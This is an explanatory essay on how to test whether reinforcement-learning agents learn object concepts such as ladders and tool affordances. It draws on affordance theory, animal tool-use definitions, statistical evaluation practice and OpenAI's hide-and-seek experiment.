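# Whether reinforcement-learning agents learn object concepts and tool uses, and how to check

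## Reinforcement learning, object concepts and tool affordances

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Researchers have used it to train programs that play video games, control robots and move around simulated worlds full of ladders, ramps, boxes and keys. Some of these programs appear to handle the objects skilfully. A program that climbs a ladder to reach a prize may have learned something general about ladders, such as that they lead to higher places, or it may have learned a habit that happens to work in the environment where it practised. Both can produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart requires being careful about what "learning about an object" means. Much of the vocabulary comes from outside computer science, including "affordance" from the psychology of perception and "tool use" from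 the study of animals.

### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called an agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or a list of nearby objects, and chooses an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network, its weights, to increase the total reward.

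Consider a small grid world with two floors of five cells each. A ladder joins the floors at column 4.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper floor | coin | | | top of ladder | |
| Lower floor | agent starts | | | foot of ladder | |

The agent receives the whole grid as input and has four actions: left, right, up and down. "Up" works only at the foot of the ladder and "down" only at its top. Anywhere else, they leave the agent where it was, as does walking into a wall. The only reward is 1, for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode (one attempt). The shortest solution takes seven actions: right three times, up, left three times.

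The network's weights start out random, so its actions are more or less random too. An agent choosing evenly among four actions would begin with that exact sequence once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts, though in a long episode it will also reach the coin by roundabout routes. When it reaches the coin, the training algorithm makes the actions that led there a little more probable. Most algorithms also multiply later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay, so training favours shorter routes. With γ = 0.9, the coin is worth 0.9⁶, about 0.53, from the starting cell and 0.9³, about 0.73, from the foot of the ladder.

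Agents learn slowly when rewards are rare. In *Reasoning and Generalization in RL*, Wenke, Saunders and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a 12-by-12 grid version of the trap-tube task, a tool-use puzzle from animal research. The task gave a reward only for the complete solution. A standard algorithm failed in all five runs but succeeded in all five when given an added reward for curiosity, after an average of about 102,000 episodes.

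After successful training, the agent in the ladder world walks to the ladder and climbs it every time. This world is small enough to write the policy as a table, with one action for each of the ten cells. But the table would not show why the agent climbs there, because "climb where the ladder is" and "go up at column 4" produce the same ten entries. A neural network is harder to interpret. Even a small one, with 30 inputs (three yes-or-no entries per cell, for agent, ladder and coin), one layer of 64 units and four outputs, has 2,244 adjustable numbers. None is labeled "ladder", and most affect many decisions.

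### What there is to know about an object

An object concept is knowledge of a kind of object, its properties or its continued existence that guides an agent's actions across changes in location, appearance and task. This definition covers several abilities, and an agent may learn some without the others.

One is sorting objects into categories, such as treating a wooden ladder and a steel one as the same kind of thing and a bookshelf as a different kind. Another is knowing an object's properties, such as whether a ladder is heavy, solid or movable. Object permanence, which means treating an object as still there when it is out of sight, belongs with the properties. It can't be tested in the ladder world above, because the agent always sees the whole grid. If a screen hid column 4 after the first step, object permanence would become relevant, but the policy would need some memory of earlier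 observations. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) note in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a policy can use the whole history of an episode, for example through a recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step.

The remaining kind of knowledge is about what an object allows the agent to do, called its affordance. This kind matters most for ladders and tools.

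### From Gibson's affordances to a formula

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance" in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his book on visual perception. He used it to mean anything that the surroundings make possible for an animal, whether good or bad for it. Affordances depend on the animal's body. A person can grasp a five-inch cube in one hand but not a ten-inch cube. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, whatever its colour or texture, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. Gibson also gives the example of ladders, which afford the same sort of locomotion as tree branches.

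Gibson also insisted that perceiving an affordance is different from classifying an object. A stone can serve as a missile, a paperweight, a hammer or a pendulum bob, and a person can see these uses without classifying the stone. Similarly, an artificial agent that climbs ladders, ropes and piled crates may have learned a lot about climbing without learning to distinguish ladders from the others. An image classifier may also identify ladders perfectly without having learned anything about climbing.

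Gibson left largely open how animals come to perceive affordances, holding that they pick up the information directly. In *Rediscovering Affordance*, Liao, Todi and colleagues (2021) object that this leaves out experience, since someone who tries a flight of stairs and fails ought to stop seeing it as climbable. They propose that people learn affordances by reinforcement, and they built a virtual robot that learned to operate buttons and knobs this way. Its behaviour followed the trends in human data, but people adapted faster, which the researchers take as a sign that reinforcement is not the full explanation. They also cite a useful distinction by the design researcher William Gaver between hidden affordances, which are real but not perceptible, and false ones, which an observer perceives wrongly, as when a ladder painted on a wall looks climbable.

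Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues (2020), in *What can I do here?*, put the idea into the mathematics of reinforcement learning. They begin with the intent of an action, meaning the outcome it is supposed to have. Let P(· | s, a) stand for the actual probabilities of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s, and let Iₐ(s) stand for the intended probabilities. State s affords action a if

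d(Iₐ(s), P(· | s, a)) ≤ ε

where d is a distance between two probability distributions and ε, a number from 0 to 1, is the tolerance. For d they use total variation: add up the absolute differences in probability over all states and take half the sum. The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The affordances, for a given set of intents, are the state-action pairs that pass.

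In the ladder world, let the intent of "up" be to stand one floor higher in the same column. At the foot of the ladder, the action always achieves this, so d = 0 and the pair passes at any tolerance. One cell to the left of the ladder, "up" leaves the agent where it is. All the intended probability is on the upper cell and all the actual probability is on the lower one, so d = ½(1 + 1) = 1 and the pair fails for every ε below 1.

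If the ladder is slippery, so that the climb succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at the foot, the distance becomes ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. The foot of the ladder still affords going up when ε = 0.25, but no cell in the world does when ε = 0.1, so whoever applies the definition has to decide how reliable an action must be.

The formula has no term for objects. Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately assume no object classes, and in their account states afford actions. Connecting the affordance to the ladder requires comparing worlds. If we move the ladder to column 2, the state-action pair that passes moves with it.

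The formula also doesn't contain reward. In an example from Khetarpal and colleagues, a coffee machine affords making coffee even to an agent that is about to go to bed and would be better off without any. Similarly, the ladder still affords climbing if someone moves the coin downstairs, although a well-trained agent then has no reason to go up. This matters for evaluation because a policy trained by reward shows only which actions the agent takes, and an agent that doesn't climb may still have learned that it could.

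P describes the environment and the agent's body, so the ladder affords climbing to an agent with random weights just as much as to a trained one. Whether the agent has learned the affordance depends on whether anything in its network tracks which pairs pass. Khetarpal and colleagues deliberately built a component to do this. They trained a small network on random movements in a box with a dividing wall to predict whether a given push would achieve a given intent, and it correctly predicted that a push to the right achieves nothing when there is a wall just to the right. They then used it to filter the training data of a second network, which predicted where the agent would end up. For a leftward push longer than any in training, all five networks trained with the filter made reasonable predictions, compared with one of five trained without it. An ordinary reward-trained agent has no component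 built and labelled for this purpose, so evidence that it has learned something equivalent has to come from elsewhere.

Two limits of the definition matter for ladders. The designers supply the intents in advance, so the agent does not discover them. The 2020 experiments also deal with single small actions, whereas Liao and colleagues point out that people normally speak of affordances for larger ones such as grasping or sitting. Climbing an eight-rung ladder is clearly one of the larger ones. *Temporally Abstract Partial Models*, by Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, extends affordances to "options", which are courses of action lasting several steps.

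### Which uses of a ladder are tool use

An object can have affordances without being a tool. Researchers on animal behaviour have argued since the 1960s over what counts as tool use, and Dani and Ramsey (2025), in *Tool Use Beyond Humans*, report that no consensus has emerged. They write that the main point of reference is a 2011 definition by Shumaker and colleagues. Under this definition, tool use means that an animal uses an external object, loose or at least manipulable, to change more efficiently the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or the animal itself. The animal must hold and directly manipulate the object during or before use and be responsible for orienting it properly.

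On this account, tool use involves a user, a tool and a target that the tool affects. Dani and Ramsey give the example of a rock climber gripping the protrusions of a boulder, which may take great skill but isn't tool use because it involves only the climber and the rock. The same is true of an agent climbing a fixed ladder. Carrying a ladder to a ledge and then climbing it is different, because the agent has moved one object to change its own position. Animals do this too. Gold (2002), in *Ladder Use and Clubbing by a Bonobo*, describes a captive ape that used fallen branches as ladders to get past the protective sheaths around trees. Johnston and Røyrvik (2020), in *Data-Driven Inference Reveals Distinct and Conserved Dynamic Pathways of Tool Use Emergence*, list "prop-climb" among the 22 modes of tool use in the catalogue by Shumaker and colleagues.

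Not everyone would count the carried ladder as tool use. St. Amant and Horton (2007), in *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, require either a dynamic mechanical interaction between tool and target, such as striking or prying, or a flow of information through the tool, as when a gorilla tests the depth of water with a stick. This excludes a chimpanzee that stacks boxes and climbs them to reach fruit. They argue that stacking and climbing are separate behaviours and that neither alone is tool use. A long pause between the two would also disqualify the case under Benjamin Beck's older definition, which required the animal to hold the tool "during or just prior to use", although it seems odd that a pause should matter.

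| Behaviour | Shumaker and colleagues | St. Amant and Horton |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing a fixed ladder | No | No |
| Pushing a loose ladder out of the way | No | No |
| Carrying a ladder to a ledge and climbing it | Yes | No, if it counts like the stacked boxes |
| Knocking the coin off the ledge with a hand-held ladder | Yes | Yes |

The objection about the pause is much weaker now, because the 2011 definition drops the word "just". St. Amant and Horton's other worry is harder to dismiss. If a stack of boxes is a tool, then a mound of earth that an animal builds to stand on would seem to be one too. Research on artificial agents has still tended to define tools broadly. Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, quote the mechanical half of St. Amant and Horton's definition, then count a simulated agent as a tool user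 because the objects it holds extend its reach to a reward. For agents, the practical definition is a broad one, in which tool use means moving or holding one object in order to change something else or the agent's own reach. This includes the carried ladder but not the fixed one.

Meeting the definition of tool use does not prove understanding. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment in which woodpecker finches that use tools did no better on physical puzzles than those that do not.

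### Training distributions and two kinds of test

The training distribution is the range of situations that the training process can produce. Suppose the program that builds the ladder world puts the ladder in column 3, 4 or 5 and the coin in any of the five upper cells, giving fifteen possible layouts. A ladder in column 2 would be outside the distribution, as would a third floor or a rope in place of the ladder. A novel test task is one that an evaluator builds outside this distribution.

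In a zero-shot test the agent faces a new situation with no further training. Kirk and colleagues forbid the evaluator from using any data from the test environments to adjust the policy. *Explore-Go* (2024) likewise rules out fine-tuning or adaptation. The weights stay fixed, although a policy with memory can still adapt its behavior to what it has seen earlier in the same episode.

A "new" layout can come from inside or outside the training distribution. If researchers train an agent on twelve of the fifteen layouts and test it on the other three, the test layouts are unseen but come from the same distribution. Procgen, a widely used set of computer-generated games, works this way. Agents usually train on 200 levels of a game, and researchers then test them on the full range of levels. Success there is evidence against simple memorising of levels, but it doesn't show what the agent would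 do with a ladder in column 2. That requires a test outside the distribution. Kirk and colleagues complain that much research uses neither kind of test and evaluates agents in exactly the environment where they trained.

Researchers often report the generalisation gap, the difference between an agent's performance in training and in the test. The gap can mislead if the two scores aren't reported with it, since an agent that acts at random in both has a gap of zero.

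A fine-tuning test gives the agent further training on the new task and measures how fast and how well it learns compared with agents that lacked the earlier training. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained in XLand, a large family of simulated 3D worlds and games, and reports both their zero-shot performance on held-out tasks and their quick fine-tuning on complex tasks outside the training distribution. In the ladder world, one could replace the ladder with a rope and count the episodes that a ladder-trained agent and an untrained one each need before they reach the coin reliably. If the ladder-trained agent needed fewer, some of its earlier learning would have carried over, but that might only be the ability to walk left and right.

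## How to turn "it learned to use a ladder" into a testable claim

Several explanations could account for an agent climbing a ladder. To test the claim that "it learned to use a ladder", an evaluator has to list what else the agent might have learned, then find situations in which the explanations would lead to different behaviour.

### Five explanations of one climb

Take a larger version of the ladder world. The agent now sees a colour image, can pick things up and put them down, and can walk into a second room. During training a brown ladder always stands in column 4 and the coin always lies upstairs. After training the agent collects the coin nearly every time.

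The weakest explanation is that the agent has memorised a route, such as right three times, up, then left three times, and follows it whatever the image shows. A memorised route can look a lot like skill. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that operate apps by clicking and typing. The researchers recorded successful runs by a leading model, then replayed the actions with a script that used no information from the screen. On OSWorld, a benchmark where each task always starts from the same state, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual theme and the starting screen, the script succeeded 6.9% of the time and the model 45.7%.

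A slightly stronger explanation is that the agent responds to colour, heading for anything brown and then pressing "up". Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then made them choose between a yellow gem and a line of another colour. Most chose the gem over a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem, so "it goes for yellow" overstates what those agents had learned. The agents received each image as three grids of numbers, or channels, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. The researchers concluded that the agents mostly detected the goal through one channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary.

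The next explanation is that the agent recognises ladders as a category. It climbs ladders of any colour in any place, but only from habit. A stronger explanation is that the agent knows ladders give access to height, so it climbs them only when the coin is upstairs. The strongest is that the agent fetches and places a ladder when, and only when, it needs the height, which would be tool use in the broad sense adopted earlier.

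The table gives what each explanation predicts when the evaluator changes one thing and allows no further training.

| Change | Memorised route | Colour response | Ladder category | Access to height | Fetching when needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder moved to column 2 | Misses the ladder | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs |
| Ladder painted blue | Climbs | Ignores it | Climbs | Climbs | Climbs |
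| Climbable grey ramp in the ladder's place | Climbs | Ignores it | Ignores it | Climbs if it also links ramps with height | Climbs on the same condition |
| Ladder looks normal but no longer works | Carries on with the route downstairs | Keeps pressing "up" | Keeps pressing "up" | Tries, then looks for another way up | Tries, then looks for another ladder |
| Ladder lying in the other room | Walks to the empty spot | Walks to the ladder if it sees it, and stays there | The same | Finds no way up | Carries it to the ledge and climbs |
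| Coin downstairs, so no ladder needed | Climbs anyway | Climbs anyway | Climbs anyway | Walks to the coin | Walks to the coin and leaves the ladder alone |

An agent could pass the first two tests without recognising ladders if it had learned both to go to column 4 and to approach brown things. It could still find the moved ladder by its colour and the painted ladder by its position. The evaluator therefore needs to test both changes together, with a blue ladder in column 2.

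The test with the coin downstairs has a similar problem. In training, whenever the agent had climbed, the coin was on the same floor as the agent, which walked straight to it. An agent could pass the test without knowing where ladders lead by following the rule "If the coin is on my floor, walk to it; otherwise go to the brown thing."

The broken ladder is a fair test only for a policy with memory. An agent without memory sees the same image before and after a failed climb, so it has no basis for acting differently. Failure with the ladder in the other room is also weak evidence if the agent never carried anything in training, since it may know what a ladder would do but not how to lift one. Gibson distinguished classifying an object from perceiving what it affords, and by that distinction, climbing the ramp is evidence that the agent knows about height, not about ladders.

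The condition "no further training" matters too. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects, platforms and ladders of a simple game and found that a reinforcement-learning agent learned most versions about as fast as the original. But the agent learned each version separately, so the result doesn't show whether an agent trained on ordinary ladders would recognise disguised ones.

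### How far one result should shift belief

A result supports one explanation over another to the extent that it was more likely under the first. The ratio of the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and it updates the odds between the explanations:

new odds = old odds × P(result | explanation A) / P(result | explanation B)

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks the agent is four times as likely to be responding to the colour brown as to be recognising ladders, so the odds for recognition are 1 to 4. The test is a blue ladder in column 2, and success means reaching the coin within 15 steps. An agent that recognises ladders should succeed 90% of the time. One that responds to brown might still get onto the ladder by chance and succeed, say, 15% of the time. A success therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.15 = 6, which changes the odds to 6 to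 4. If those are the only two possibilities, the probability of recognition rises from 20% to 60%. A failure has a ratio of 0.10/0.85, about 0.12, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 3%.

Now suppose the agent climbs the usual brown ladder in the usual place again. Under both explanations, the probability of this was, say, 95%. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds would stay the same even after a thousand more such climbs.

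The 15% for accidents can be based on a measurement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an invisible object in their maze and found that an agent heading for the yellow line stepped on it about 20% of the time. They also found that agents acting at random usually reached a goal eventually, taking 96 steps on average compared with 4 for trained agents. The coin test therefore needs a step limit, or agents could pass it by wandering.

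Five successes in a row multiply the odds by 6⁵ = 7,776 only if an agent that responds to colour would succeed or fail independently on each trial. If the blue ladder always stands against a brown wall, an agent drawn to brown will find it every time. The ratio also compares only the explanations that someone has thought of. An agent that responds to horizontal stripes would climb the blue ladder too, and the evidence would then favour "recognises ladders" over "responds to brown" when both are false.

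### Eighteen successes in twenty trials

Suppose one trained agent succeeds in 18 of 20 new layouts with ladders of new colours. Its observed success rate is 90%, but its true rate over all the layouts the evaluator might have drawn could be rather different. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. If someone repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*).

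D'Oro and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for success-or-failure data. With observed rate p, number of trials n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

For 18 successes out of 20, the Wilson interval has a centre of 0.836 and a half-width of 0.137, so it runs from about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 77% to 103%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, the textbook interval has no width, which wrongly implies that the agent can never fail, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also describes the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least the stated coverage but is often wider. For 18 out of 20, it runs from 68% to 99%.

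A success rate can mislead if it is reported without the number of trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two robot policies on a pancake task, one with 15 successes in 18 trials (83%) and the other with 11 in 17 (65%). Their 95% Wilson intervals are 61% to 94% and 41% to 83%, which overlap considerably. The trials also have to be independent. Ten attempts in each of two layouts provide less evidence than one attempt in each of twenty, and D'Oro and colleagues found that intervals that ignore such grouping greatly understate the uncertainty.

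All of this concerns one agent, but a claim about the training method also covers the other agents it would produce. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent to a single laboratory rat and an algorithm with fixed settings to a subspecies. Twenty trials of one agent, like twenty runs by one rat, don't show how much agents trained the same way differ from each other.

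Agents trained by the same method differ because training depends on a random seed, a number that fixes the network's starting weights and other chance events. In one experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on a yellow line against a black background, changing only the seed, and then offered them a red line and a green one. About as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference. Their performance in training gave no sign of these differences. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports the same kind of effect in image classifiers, where changing only the seed could substantially alter performance on stress tests.

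One trained agent is little evidence about how reliably its training method works. If an evaluator trains one agent and it passes the ladder tests, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of the method's agents that would pass runs from 2.5% to 100%. More trials on that agent do not narrow the interval, but testing more agents can. The lower end rises to 48% if five out of five agents pass, and to 69% if ten out of ten do.

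Averages can also hide the differences. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five agents score 18, 17, 3, 19 and 2 out of 20. The average is 59%, which describes none of them. Pooling the hundred trials gives a Wilson interval of 49% to 68%, which looks reasonably precise, but there were only five training runs. The evaluator should report the five scores separately, because they show that the method sometimes produces an agent that climbs and sometimes doesn't.

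The number of seeds needed depends on the question. Agarwal and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is usually tested with 3 to 10 training runs. For median scores on one set of Atari games, they found that 50 to 100 runs would be closer to what researchers need. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) puts the minimum for trustworthy intervals in its own comparisons at about 100 runs per algorithm and environment. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives guidelines for choosing the number when comparing two algorithms.

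Rare failures are even harder to detect. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, about 5% of runs went very badly, so a researcher who did ten runs would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of these failures. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found some kinds of odd behaviour in only one agent out of 512. A researcher would need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 500 runs.

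One agent is enough for a more modest claim. If it passes well-designed tests, that agent has the ability, and the method can produce the ability at least once. Patterson and colleagues call this kind of work a demonstration and consider it useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a study of how the method usually behaves.

### Fixing the tests in advance

An evaluator who chooses the tests after watching the agent can nearly always find one that it passes. If each of ten independent tests has a 5% chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The evaluator can also choose the interpretation after seeing the result. If the agent climbs a ramp, the evaluator may credit it with general knowledge of height, and if it ignores the ramp, with specific knowledge of ladders. A test can't count against the claim that the agent learned something if either result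 is accepted as support.

The scoring method also affects how well an agent appears to perform. Agarwal and colleagues describe papers that reported the highest score an agent reached at any time in training, or the best of several runs, instead of the score at the end. One method, CURL, had looked better than an older one, DER, largely because its score came from a more generous procedure. Under that same procedure, DER scored far above CURL's published result. Dubey and colleagues state that their figures are averages over "five random seeds that succeeded". These averages are a reasonable measure of how long success takes, but they can't show how often training succeeds.

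Selected videos are the extreme case. If an agent places a ladder correctly in one attempt out of ten, partly by luck, the chance of getting at least one good clip from 20 recorded attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The clip would be genuine but would mislead viewers about the agent's ability. To judge the published clips of XLand agents using ramps to reach high places, we likewise need to know how many attempts were made. D'Oro and colleagues object on similar grounds to "pass@k", a score that counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds. They prove that when every task has a fixed start and no randomness, this score equals the expected success rate of a script that stores one successful run per task and replays it blindly.

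The evaluator also has to check that each test can be solved and isn't already solved at the start. If the ladder won't fit through the door, for example, the agent will fail whatever it has learned.

A claim that meets these conditions could be that at least eight of ten agents will qualify as ladder users in the following test. The agents are trained with different seeds and have practised carrying other objects. Each faces twenty layouts outside the training distribution, with a ladder of a new colour in the other room. The coin is upstairs in ten layouts and downstairs in ten. An agent qualifies if it fetches and climbs the ladder in at least eight of the upstairs layouts and moves it in at most one of the downstairs layouts.

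### What it takes to have a concept

Even if the claim proved true, people could disagree about whether the agents have a concept of a ladder. The disagreement affects which evidence an evaluator should collect.

On one view, having a concept means having certain abilities. Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, give the example that having the concept of a cat might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. The best argument for this view, which they attribute to the philosopher Michael Dummett, is that the meaning of an inner symbol also needs explaining. If we explain an agent's skill with ladders by a ladder symbol in its head, we then have to explain what gives the symbol its meaning, and the explanations either go on forever or stop at what the agent can do. On this view, the tests that matter are behavioural: new situations, altered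 objects and controls borrowed from animal research.

Ned Block makes the classic objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He describes a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation that fits into an hour. The machine searches the list for a conversation that begins like the current one and types out the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". This is the memorised route extended to every possible situation. Block argues that the same trick would work for a robot, because its senses could deliver only a finite number of distinguishable inputs. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine falls short in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

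Block's machine is less of a worry for real agents, because its stored list would be far too long. Twenty yes-or-no differences between layouts already give more than a million combinations. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, treats this kind of growth as the mark of memorising. A memorising system's internal description grows with the amount of data, whereas a system that has found a real regularity can describe the data more briefly. But Freeborn adds that shortcuts are brief too. The rule "brown means up" is shorter than any theory of ladders. Success over a wide range of tests therefore makes a stored list very implausible, but the agent may still be using a shortcut that nobody thought to test for.

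Others say that having a concept means having an internal state that tracks the object. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes the tradition behind this view, in which a state represents something by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. If that is right, probes, which are small classifiers that read properties from a network's activations, provide direct evidence of concepts. The best argument for the view is that an agent can know things it has no present use for. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) describe a rat for which the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant until it looks for a place to climb out. They also point out that a network being fine-tuned for a new task needs the right information in a usable form, whether or not it used that information before.

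Information about the ladder is easy to find, because the raw image carries it and so does anything that depends on the image. Baker and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to count only information that a simple decoder can extract. That still doesn't settle what the state represents. In the training world, "brown thing", "column 4", "ladder" and "way up" always occur together, so a state that tracks one of them tracks them all. To separate the five explanations, a probe needs the same altered situations as a behavioural test.

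A more demanding view requires that the agent also use the state. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes representations as parts of a system whose function is to encode information about outside things and so drive appropriate behaviour. The best argument for this view is that a "ladder" signal can't be the reason the agent climbs if nothing else in the network depends on it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate this added requirement with a feature, a pattern of internal activity, in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and only that bridge produced its strongest responses. When researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Intervening on activations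 or weights in this way is the most direct test of whether a system uses a state.

Testing an agent with altered objects can also provide evidence of use, without inspecting the network's internals. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms, which suggests that the frogs relied only on those features to hunt. The inference fails if the unnatural object triggers a different mechanism than the natural one does.

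Showing that a state has an effect does not settle what it represents either. Researchers have known for decades which part of a frog's brain drives it to snap at small moving things, but they still dispute whether the activity there represents prey or something simpler. An agent might also use its "ladder" signal when climbing but not when fetching. Under Harding's criterion, which credits a system with a representation only relative to a particular task, the agent would then represent ladders for climbing but not for fetching. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this criterion makes claims about representation less general.

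Margolis and Laurence argue that these views differ over what explains thought, so giving each its own word wouldn't settle the dispute. They say the same move would make almost any disagreement look verbal. The views also lead to different interpretations of the same result. Suppose a probe decodes "ladder ahead" from a network almost perfectly, but erasing the signal doesn't change the agent's climbing. Someone who requires only tracking would say the agent has the concept, while someone who requires use would say that this signal, at least, isn't the concept. The finding would hardly matter to someone who cares only about abilities, as long as the agent still passes the behavioral tests.

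The earlier definition of an object concept comes closest to requiring use, since the knowledge has to guide action. Showing that an agent meets it therefore takes more than one kind of evidence. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) likewise looks for agreement among several tests before judging whether a network fits a theory of concepts.

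## What behaviour in training shows, in the hide-and-seek experiment

The best-known case of reward-trained agents using tools is a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) describe simulated agents at the AI company OpenAI that came to build forts, climb ramps and ride on boxes, although touching an object earned them no reward. Most of the evidence is how the agents behaved in the environment where they trained. Such evidence is usually weak, but here it rules out quite a lot of alternative explanations.

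### The game and its six stages

Each game has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps and randomly placed walls. It lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and no agent is rewarded, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, every hider receives a reward of 1 at each step if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. The only other part of the reward is a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the arena.

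Agents can move, turn, grab objects and lock them in place. Grabbing binds the closest object to the agent while the action stays on. Agents can only grab or lock objects that are nearby and in front of them, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

The agents train by playing against each other, so a new strategy on one side changes the problem for the other. Six stages followed.

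| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes so far | What changed in the movement records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Running and chasing | Hiders flee, seekers pursue | From the start | |
| 2. Forts | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them | About 25 million | Hiders move and lock more boxes during preparation |
| 3. Ramp use | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million | Ramps move more after preparation |
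| 4. Ramp defence | Hiders take the ramps to the arena's edge and lock them | About 110 million | Hiders lock more ramps during preparation |
| 5. Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million | Boxes move slightly more after preparation |
| 6. Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | About 458 million | Hiders lock more boxes during preparation |

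The last timing comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. The early timings are rounded. Baker and colleagues also report that agents trained with the default settings took 132.3 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach ramp defence.

The published curves come from only three training runs, but Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, reproduced the first four stages with the original settings. Yi Wu worked on both studies, so the replication isn't fully independent. In an arena double the size, the agents needed almost twice as long to reach ramp defence with the same computing power.

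The number of stages also depended on how varied the training was. With random walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one agent and the boxes never varied in number or shape. Without walls, four stages appeared when team sizes and boxes varied over their full range, but only two appeared when each team had one agent. In that last case, the hiders sometimes just ran away holding a box as a shield.

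Walls, boxes and ramps start in different places each game, so a fixed sequence of moves would rarely get a seeker over a wall. This rules out a memorised route as the explanation for the agent's climbing. The agent can't be responding to colour either, because the agents receive no colour information. Dragging a ramp to a fort and climbing it is tool use in the broad sense.

### What the movement records leave open

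To track the stages, Baker and colleagues recorded how far boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, separately for the preparation phase and the whole game. Reward alone would have been a poor guide, because neither team's reward changes if both improve equally. The hiders' reward also kept falling even after they discovered surf defence, which the researchers think happened because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

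The researchers also considered the movement records insufficient. Total movement does not show where an object went, and someone has to invent a new measure for every new behaviour. In another experiment, they trained agents on curiosity alone, with a bonus for reaching rarely visited states. When the bonus depended only on the positions of the boxes, the agents moved boxes a lot, but OpenAI describes this movement as seemingly undirected in its own account of the project. A high score for box movement could therefore come from building a fort or from pushing boxes about at random.

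Richer records of behaviour help somewhat. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) collected 100 games from each of four saved hide-and-seek policies, one for each of the first four stages. A program grouped the shuffled games by how the agents moved, without data on which policy had produced each game, and its clusters corresponded well to the human labels. So the stages people described are real differences in behaviour. But the movements in fort building and ramp defence were slightly more alike than those in ramp use and ramp defence. A grouping by what agents know about ramps would put the two ramp stages together.

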